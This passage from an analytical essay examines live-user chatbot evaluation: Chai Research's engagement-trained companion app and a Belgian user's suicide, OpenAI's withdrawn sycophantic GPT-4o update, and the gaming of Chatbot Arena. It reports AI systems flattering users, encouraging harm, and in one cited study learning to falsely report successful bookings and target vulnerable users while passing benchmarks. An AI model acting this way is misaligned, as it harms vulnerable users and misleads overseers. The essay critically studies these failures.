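Conversation length is quicker to measure than retention, but of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the last two could easily be chance. These figures are relative gains, so if 10% of users returned on day 30 without a reward model, about 13% would have returned with the best one.

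Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points). One that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, and so mainly learned to avoid the worst replies, increased conversation length by 8.7%.

The average conversation length also leaves out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1%, or roughly 500 conversations, had more than 5,000. With lengths this skewed, the average doesn't converge however much data one collects, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of at most 100 messages. This cutoff is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the people most likely to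 have become dependent on the app. It can also distort comparisons, because if a better reward model lengthens a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation is no longer counted and the average falls.

### Blending models

Different entrants' models had different strengths, and the company found a simple way to combine them. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that randomly picked one of three open models, each with 6 to 13 billion parameters, to write each reply. Each model received the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so each influenced the others. Beauchamp says this helps because a user who gets half the replies from a clever model and half from a funny one will experience a companion that is both.

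The paper counts a user as engaged at time t if the user interacts with the app within a short window around t. The engagement of a group is then

E(t) = (users in the group who interact around time t) / (all users assigned to the group)

and the result for each chatbot is its E(t) divided by that of a baseline chatbot. Lu and colleagues describe the measure as average time spent per visiting user, but the denominator includes people who never came back. A chatbot can therefore score higher by bringing more people back, by keeping each of them longer, or both.

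Each of the three models alone had lower engagement than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, then the obvious competitor. The blend had higher engagement and retention than GPT-3.5 and used about a twentieth of the computing per reply. The result is impressive if it holds, but the evidence has gaps. The paper's text gives groups of at least 10,000 users and results for day 20, while a figure caption gives 5,000 users and day 30, and the results have no error margins. The company had also fine-tuned the small models for conversation and given them a reward model trained on its own users. The paper mentions no similar fine-tuning or reward model for GPT-3.5.

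Ranking single models in a contest does not show which ones to blend, because the best product may include a model that would lose on its own. The company later accepted blends and reward models as entries too.

### The claim of 68% more engagement

The white paper's main result is that a combination of the top contest models produced 68% more engagement than GPT-3.5. This figure comes from multiplying the results of two separate comparisons (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). Over four months, the company's own models reached day-30 engagement 20% above GPT-3.5's, and the combined contest models then scored 40% above the company's own models.

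The arithmetic is correct, but the white paper describes no test that assigned some users to the combined contest models and others to GPT-3.5. Multiplying the gains assumes that the second gain would have been as large among the users in the first comparison, which may not be true, since the app's users and design kept changing. The white paper also gives no group sizes or error margins. If each gain had a margin of 4.5 points, like the retention results above, the 68% would be uncertain by about 8 points. Only the second gain is due to the contest, and part of it may come from the blending rather than from any entrant's model.

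Even if the 68% figure were perfectly accurate, it would not measure users' welfare. Beauchamp put a typical session at 90 minutes. People who stay longer may be enjoying themselves more or finding it harder to stop, and screen time doesn't distinguish between the two. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit from regular use. Heavier use doesn't prove harm either, since some changes meant to benefit people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also increased use.

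### A more controlled contest that was planned

An early announcement by Chai Research described a contest that would have revealed more about training methods. Every entrant would have started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and received a large dataset and the company's reward model. The company would then have retrained the winners' models at 6 and 13 billion parameters.

A shared base model would have stopped entrants from winning just by starting with a stronger one. Retraining the winners at larger sizes was also a good idea, since Li found that the best method can change with model size. The plan would not have completely isolated the method, because entrants could still have used different data, and giving everyone the reward model would have encouraged them to tune their entries to its quirks.

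In the contest that went ahead, developers submitted models of different sizes, fine-tuned on whatever data they liked.

The company's own experiments came closer to isolating the effect of a single method. Irvine and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-J, fine-tuned by different developers, each with and without the same reward model. Compared with the company's chatbot alone, the other chatbot lengthened conversations by 16%, the reward model by 37%, and the two together by 54%. The reward model therefore helped both chatbots by about the same amount. This is good evidence that best-of-N selection does what its designers wanted, at least on versions of GPT-J. The 16% difference between the chatbots also shows how much fine-tuning can matter when the base model is identical.

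### The death of a Belgian user

In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a Chai character called Eliza. He was in his thirties, had two young children and had become extremely anxious about climate change, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. His widow gave the newspaper the chat logs and said that without Eliza he would still be alive.

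Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that the chatbot had expressed love and jealousy and told him, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." His widow also said it had encouraged him to kill himself. One case cannot show how much the chatbot contributed to his death, and no contest entrant's model was involved because the contest had not yet opened. But Chai Research was already training for engagement. Its co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because Chai Research itself had made the model "more emotional, fun and engaging."

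Beauchamp said the company had worked around the clock to add a notice under conversations about unsafe subjects. Vice's reporters tested the app afterwards, and it still gave them harmful information about suicide when they asked for it.

In June 2023 the company published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues), which describes a check on every new character. The system feeds the character thousands of past conversations, runs a safety classifier on its replies and discards the character if too many replies look unsafe. To measure safety across the platform, Lu and colleagues calculated the share of words in users' conversations that appeared in a dictionary of terms about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share fell after major updates, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. The dictionary is a poor proxy for the danger in the Belgian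 case, because the sentence about paradise probably contains no word on such a list.

A contest ranking would be no better at detecting this kind of danger. Even if a reviewer read all 5,000 replies from one entrant's test and found nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, at the usual 95% confidence level. By Beauchamp's figures, 1.4 million people used the app each day and a typical session had about 150 messages, or about 210 million replies a day. At 0.06%, about 126,000 of them would be dangerous.

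Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later required four companion apps to describe their safeguards between July and September 2025. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, eSafety reported that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages, more than two years after Beauchamp had promised a notice that would do so. When the app flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a model trained to tell the user so. Chai also failed to check the outputs of all the models it used and had no robust way to keep children out. Since receiving the regulator's questions, the company has begun redirecting messages linked to certain harms as users send them. It has also limited chatting to paying subscribers, according to eSafety.

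### User choice and guardrails

Chai Research has a serious argument for fewer restrictions. Adults have many legitimate reasons to want dark fiction, rude jokes or a bad-tempered character, and a few large AI companies have no special authority over their taste. The company made this case when it announced its 65-billion-parameter model, writing that guardrails "can ruin an experience and frustrate users". It accepted the app stores' rules on sexual or graphic content involving minors. It also said it had cut its filter's "false-negative rate" by 80% without making the AI less safe. In context, this seems to mean that the filter blocked fewer harmless messages.

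Beauchamp adds that people can talk to a companion at three in the morning without being judged, and that users with depression or eating disorders have told the company that talking to one helps them. He also argues that consumers can't be tricked, because anyone who is bored can switch to another app.

Critics doubt that the most vulnerable users are choosing freely. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, saw "an extremely strong emotional dependence" in the Belgian man's conversations. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, accuses companion apps of "entrapping and entrancing" young people. The freedom to switch apps offers little protection to a user who has become dependent. The grateful messages that Beauchamp describes are no doubt sincere, but people who left the app feeling worse are less likely to have sent one.

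The company has tested whether safer chatbots retain fewer users, with mixed results. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on replies that users had rewritten, as described in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023). A model trained on all the rewrites kept 27.6% more users after 30 days than a baseline model, while one trained only on rewrites that had passed a safety filter kept 20.6% more. The less safe model did better, but it also had more training data. When the researchers filtered that model's output, its gain over the baseline rose to 34.5%.

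Lu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of safety is good for retention. They may be right, but they give no group sizes, and the 7-point gap could be chance if the margins of error were like those in the reward-model experiment. Their safety score also came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so the test is of little use for judging emotional dependence or bad advice given in a kind tone. Still, it provides no evidence that filtering drove users away. A more useful test would run the same chatbot with and without a crisis filter, then ask both groups a month later how they were doing, including those who had stopped using the app.

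## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and within days it began restoring the old version because the new one flattered people. Although this was one company's A/B-tested release rather than a live-user competition, OpenAI chose the winner largely by live users' approval, as most of these competitions do. It later explained what it had missed by relying on that approval.

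### How the update passed its tests

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

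OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for a model retrained without the thumbs signal. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI staff reached a similar conclusion internally, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

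According to the investigation, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back the next day. The results of the offline behaviour tests were also good. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.

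The only warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more specific account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI put good numbers from users ahead of a few experts' impressions.

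OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about its absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The public reaction may have differed so much from the A/B test because a single compliment is pleasant, and the pattern becomes obvious only when people compare many conversations. Another possibility is that most users still liked HH and only the most vocal ones hated it. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to settle this.

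The rollback did not completely remove the problem. OpenAI restored a March version called GG, but chief executive Sam Altman had implicitly criticised that version too when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Restoring the previous winner offers limited protection if it won the same kind of test.

### How approval turns into flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the mechanism mathematically. It begins with people who, when they compare two answers, tend to favour the one that endorses what they already believe. A reward model trained on those choices learns to give agreeing answers a higher average score. Training against that reward model then makes agreement more common. For a small amount of training, the change is approximately

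change in share of agreeing answers ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

where p is the share of answers that agreed before training, β is the strength of the training, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards for agreeing and other answers. If r₁ is higher than r₀, sycophancy rises.

A modest preference can have a large effect. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and users choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the odds of agreement are then multiplied by e^(0.2β). With β = 10, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model agrees 88% of the time. (The approximation above no longer works for a change this large.)

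Real training also uses other rewards, which can counteract the drift. A reward for accuracy, for example, gives a lower score to a response that agrees with a false belief. Weakening OpenAI's main reward signal could therefore have a large effect even if users' taste for agreement had not changed.

The company then ran A/B tests to see whether users liked the result, measuring thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on such tests, so the good result confirmed that the training had achieved its target but was weak evidence that the target was right.

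Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common in their computational experiments and caused drift towards sycophancy in every configuration they considered. They derived a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy increasing. Users are often right, so a developer would still have to recognise when the user's situation doesn't warrant agreement.

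*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related pattern in thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their judgement, received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This doesn't show that the troubling behaviour caused the higher ratings, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

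### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains directly on thumbs ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they retrained the model on the ratings.

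In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted that encouragement.

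Then the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than the original model.

A live-user competition could easily reward such a model. If those 2% went from giving a thumbs-up half the time to giving one every time, the model's overall approval would rise by one percentage point, even though the most vulnerable users were getting much worse advice.

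Two possible remedies also had limited success. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

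These models were small by current standards, and Williams and colleagues deliberately programmed some simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would do the same. It does show that a model can learn in training to find a tiny exploitable minority without anyone intending it to.

### How chatbots affect the people who use them

Experiments have tested whether people like sycophancy and how it affects them. In the live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat their behaviour as justified or to one instructed to treat it as unjustified.

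After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its quality 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants described both versions as objective about equally often, so they seem to have enjoyed the agreement without recognising it as bias.

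The comparison exaggerates the case against ordinary agreement, because the other model's responses were disapproving. Some of the rating gap may reflect people's dislike of being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral model that gave several perspectives without taking the user's side.

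In their longest study, 1,364 Americans were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated it as more understanding and more helpful than users of the neutral one rated theirs. But by the end, they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They didn't spend less time with other people.

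That is a modest effect, and social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference from the neutral group in two of the study's main outcomes, how well people felt understood by others and their intellectual humility. Sycophancy also had no distinct effect on participants' emotional well-being. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep, so the result may overstate the effect of everyday use.

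In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic style, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

OpenAI had already helped MIT researchers run a trial on the wider effects of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

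People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes over the month are hard to interpret.

The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative, and they suggest that an engaging design is not always worse. People with the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.35 for text users. At the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. The advantages of the voice versions shrank or disappeared with heavy use. Time spent therefore did not reliably indicate better or worse welfare, which is also a problem for Chai Research's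 screen-time target.

### The protests when GPT-4o was removed

Developers still have reason to consider what users like. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The protesters wanted the GPT-4o model that had stayed in use, not the HH update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

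Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 of the posts. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

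These users had an important point. They knew things about their own work and lives that OpenAI's testers didn't, and a model that does worse on a benchmark can still be better for someone who has spent months learning to use it. Warmth is also different from sycophancy. A company that treated all affection for a chatbot as a sign of a problem would be patronising and wrong about some of its customers.

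The protests are weaker evidence about users in general. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers far more posts, about 57,400 classifiable ones, but they also come from a protest, so the larger sample doesn't make them representative of all users.

Wanting a model back also doesn't prove that it was good for you. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm, relationship-seeking version instead of a cool one, one more would show this pattern. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) goes further and interprets #Keep4o as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgement about lost capability. That seems too sweeping,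 because some users described specific damage to their work.

The commercial pressure also continued. Experts cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries said GPT-5 validated users less and handled mental health crises better. But in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

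### Which signals would have caught the fault

After the rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings would probably reduce the effect of novelty, but asking users the same question later would not have been enough. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbot lost most of its early lead within a month but was still ahead. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot kept its higher ratings throughout.

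Asking users a different question can work better. Kirk and colleagues found that users considered the warm chatbot more engaging but no more helpful, so a helpfulness rating would have removed its advantage. But people in the other study rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful. Users may find it easier to tell warmth from usefulness than to tell agreement from good advice.

Surveys about users' lives have a better chance of detecting such harm. To find a difference of 0.20 standard deviations with 80% power, a company needs about 390 people per version. If everyday use reduced the effect to 0.02, it would need about 39,000. Either sample size is feasible for a service with 500 million weekly users, and a three-week delay is reasonable for a product that had received five major updates in about a year. The company would have to choose the outcomes in advance, because otherwise it could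 find a reassuring one among many.

Sycophancy tests cost even less to run. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. With that many posts, a developer could detect a rise of about 4.5 percentage points between two versions. A test like this would probably have caught HH because its flattery was so blatant, but simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that it could miss a model that flatters only a few people.

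Expert reviewers did raise concerns, and OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Expert judgement deserves more weight after this episode, but we can't tell from one correct warning how often the experts are wrong. A company could find out by recording its experts' objections before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

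Even a good outcome survey could miss the worst cases if the company looked only at averages. An average decline of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone declined trivially, or that 2% of users declined by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. The company would need to look separately at the people whose lives had got worse.

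## Chatbot Arena: public voting and how it has been gamed

OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update privately. Chatbot Arena similarly asks users to choose between models, but the voting is public, the models come from rival companies, and developers advertise the results. The site began as a research project, became a company called LMArena in 2025 and was renamed Arena in January 2026. Outside researchers have studied it closely, so we know a lot about how developers behave when public votes determine their models' rankings.

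### What happens to one vote

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can pick a winner at once or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors can also compare two models they choose themselves, but those votes don't count.

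A model could reveal its identity in its answers, so the site filters out conversations that contain names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". The conversations that Chiang and colleagues analysed were mostly short, averaging 1.3 turns, with about 95 tokens (word fragments) per prompt and 269 per answer.

The vote then goes into the Bradley–Terry calculation. Because the program fits all the scores together, the vote on the landlord letter slightly changes the scores of models that never saw it. The site also calculates a margin of error for each score, which gives each model a range. In the method that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

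### Which models meet

Drawing pairs completely at random would waste many votes on mismatches. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs whose results are still uncertain:

chance of drawing a pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is their variance. The difference between the two terms is how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty. At the same variance, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000.

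The program weights each vote by one divided by its pair's chance of being drawn, so that frequently drawn pairs don't dominate the scores.

The current rules are looser. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says that public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but that new and leading ones can appear more often. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models. Arena says its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever those chances are. But a model that appears more often gets a more precise score, and its developer sees more of what people ask.

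### Adjusting for length and formatting

A long answer with headings and bullet points can win votes because it looks thorough. Arena's remedy, style control, adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in formatting)

The program estimates the weights w₁ and w₂ together with the scores from the votes. If voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, that preference gives a model with longer answers an advantage of about 35 Elo points. Style control keeps this advantage out of the model's score.

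Style control can correct too much or too little. Sometimes a longer answer wins because it includes a warning the user needed, and style control then removes some of the credit it deserved. Style control also corrects only for measured features, such as length. Flattery and false confidence can still raise a model's score without making its answers longer.

### Paid by the developers it ranks

In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, up from about 3 million votes in April 2025. There is now roughly one vote for every nine conversations, although some conversations took place in a chat mode that doesn't ask for votes.

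Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. The Next Web (2026) reports that the money comes from AI Evaluations, a service that sells model developers and other companies detailed analysis of how Arena's users judge their products. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly. The company's funding announcement, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, says that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models.

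All three companies also compete on the leaderboard, which gives Arena a conflict of interest. Arena has a financial reason to let its biggest customers test as many models as they like. This is a more realistic worry than customers buying higher scores, since Arena would lose most of its value if people thought they could.

### How close the leaders are

In early September 2026, the top ten text models were within about 15 points of one another. At that gap, the first-ranked model would beat the tenth in about 52% of votes, so someone who used both for a day might not be able to tell which ranked higher.

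The average gap between adjacent models in the top ten is under 2 points, and distinguishing two models that close would take about 340,000 head-to-head votes. Arena's calculation also uses votes against other opponents, which reduces the number needed, but the exact order within the top ten will often depend on chance.

Developers still care about their Chatbot Arena rankings. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a company could hardly retake first place so quickly without testing several versions at once.

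### Private variants

The paper is the most thorough outside audit of the site. It combines data on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

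"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified unreleased models by collecting battles from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. This method is imperfect because models sometimes get their own origin wrong. The paper attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 to Google, and none to academic labs. Meta also had 16 variants on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

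Singh and colleagues object that a developer could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. They say the policy allowing this was undisclosed and benefited a few preferred companies.

LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published rules that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating had settled. But the rules didn't mention testing many variants in parallel. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised to say explicitly that this was allowed. Anyone who had read the rules could have known about private tests, but would probably not have guessed that one company was running 27 of them.

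LMArena also denied favouritism. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But even if this policy applies to every developer, it favours companies that can afford to build dozens of variants.

### The best of ten

As in Chai Research's contest, the entry with the best score is often a lucky one. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and the site measures each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 15 points too high on average. In September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place was no larger than that.

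The size of the error depends on the number of variants and the number of votes for each. This table assumes independent votes, no ties and closely matched opponents:

| Equal variants tested | Average excess with 1,200 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

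In LMArena's own simulation, the excess was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. LMArena called such boosts minimal, and they are small compared with the gap between a good model and a bad one, but they could move a model most of the way up the top ten.

Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger effect. One passage of their paper puts it at about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another at about 50 points from testing 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, the organisers object that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed for the variants' scores. They also say the researchers confused chance errors with real differences between variants.

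The organisers are right about this. Picking the best of 20 variants would gain a developer 50 points only if the variants' measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6. The rest of the spread would have to come from voters really preferring some variants, and the organisers think a benchmark should help developers find those.

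In practice, the top variant's lead comes from both luck and real popularity. If ten variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 10 points, the variant with the highest measured score will be about 34 points above the average. Roughly 7 of those points come from luck and 27 from real popularity.

New votes gradually reduce the part of a model's score that came from luck. If a model enters with 15 undeserved points from 1,200 test votes and the site pools these with 2,000 new votes, about 6 of those points remain. After 10,000 new votes, fewer than 2 remain. Any advantage that came from people liking the variant stays, and whether that is good depends on why they liked it.

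Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. A developer who could keep only the higher score would therefore have gained several places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

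### Who gets the data

Every battle also gives developers information about what Arena's voters ask. A developer that serves a model through its own system sees every prompt the site sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with a high of 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Private variants also increase a developer's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

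LMArena accused the paper of undercounting open models, which made up 40.9% of the total by LMArena's count. The counts differ mostly because Singh and colleagues separated open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose code and data are also public. Those two shares add up to 38.6%.

LMArena defended showing the best models more often by saying that this gives visitors better answers. That is a reasonable way to run a free chatbot site, but it also means that the leading companies learn the most about how to stay in the lead.

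Retiring old models causes a less obvious problem. The site officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing. This happened to open models more often than proprietary ones (about 88% versus 80%).

A retired model keeps its old results while the questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from about 24% in April 2023 to 43.5% by January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. If D was retired before the second task became common, B kept its wins from the first task without taking the losses it would have had on the second. The final ranking then put B too high and D too low, even though every vote was honest.

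### Training on Arena's questions

Many of Arena's questions are repeats, which makes it easier to prepare for than a live contest with new questions should be. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. A developer that has collected many prompts from one month therefore has a fair idea of what users will ask in the next.

To measure how much training on Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, keeping the amount of training the same but setting the share of Arena data to 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

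| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training produced gains specific to Arena.

LMArena objected that no human voted in this experiment, so the 112% doesn't describe a gain on the actual leaderboard. The objection is fair, and automatic judges' ratings can differ from people's. The flat MMLU score also doesn't show that the improvement was worthless outside Arena, because a model can become much better at answering people's questions without learning more facts. It would have been better to ask people who had never used the site to compare the three models on their own questions.

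The experiment does show that a developer can get large gains on Arena-like prompts just by changing the training data. An entrant with more of that data has an advantage unrelated to its alignment method.

### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which quickly rose to second place. Users were confused because they didn't find it that good. The likely reason for its high ranking is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one people could use, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report on the audit.

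The organisers published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's entry and added the downloadable version of the model to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected from developers.

In an example given by Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data for training models, someone asked the customised version what time it was. It replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. Style control could correct for some of the formatting, but probably not for the constant friendliness.

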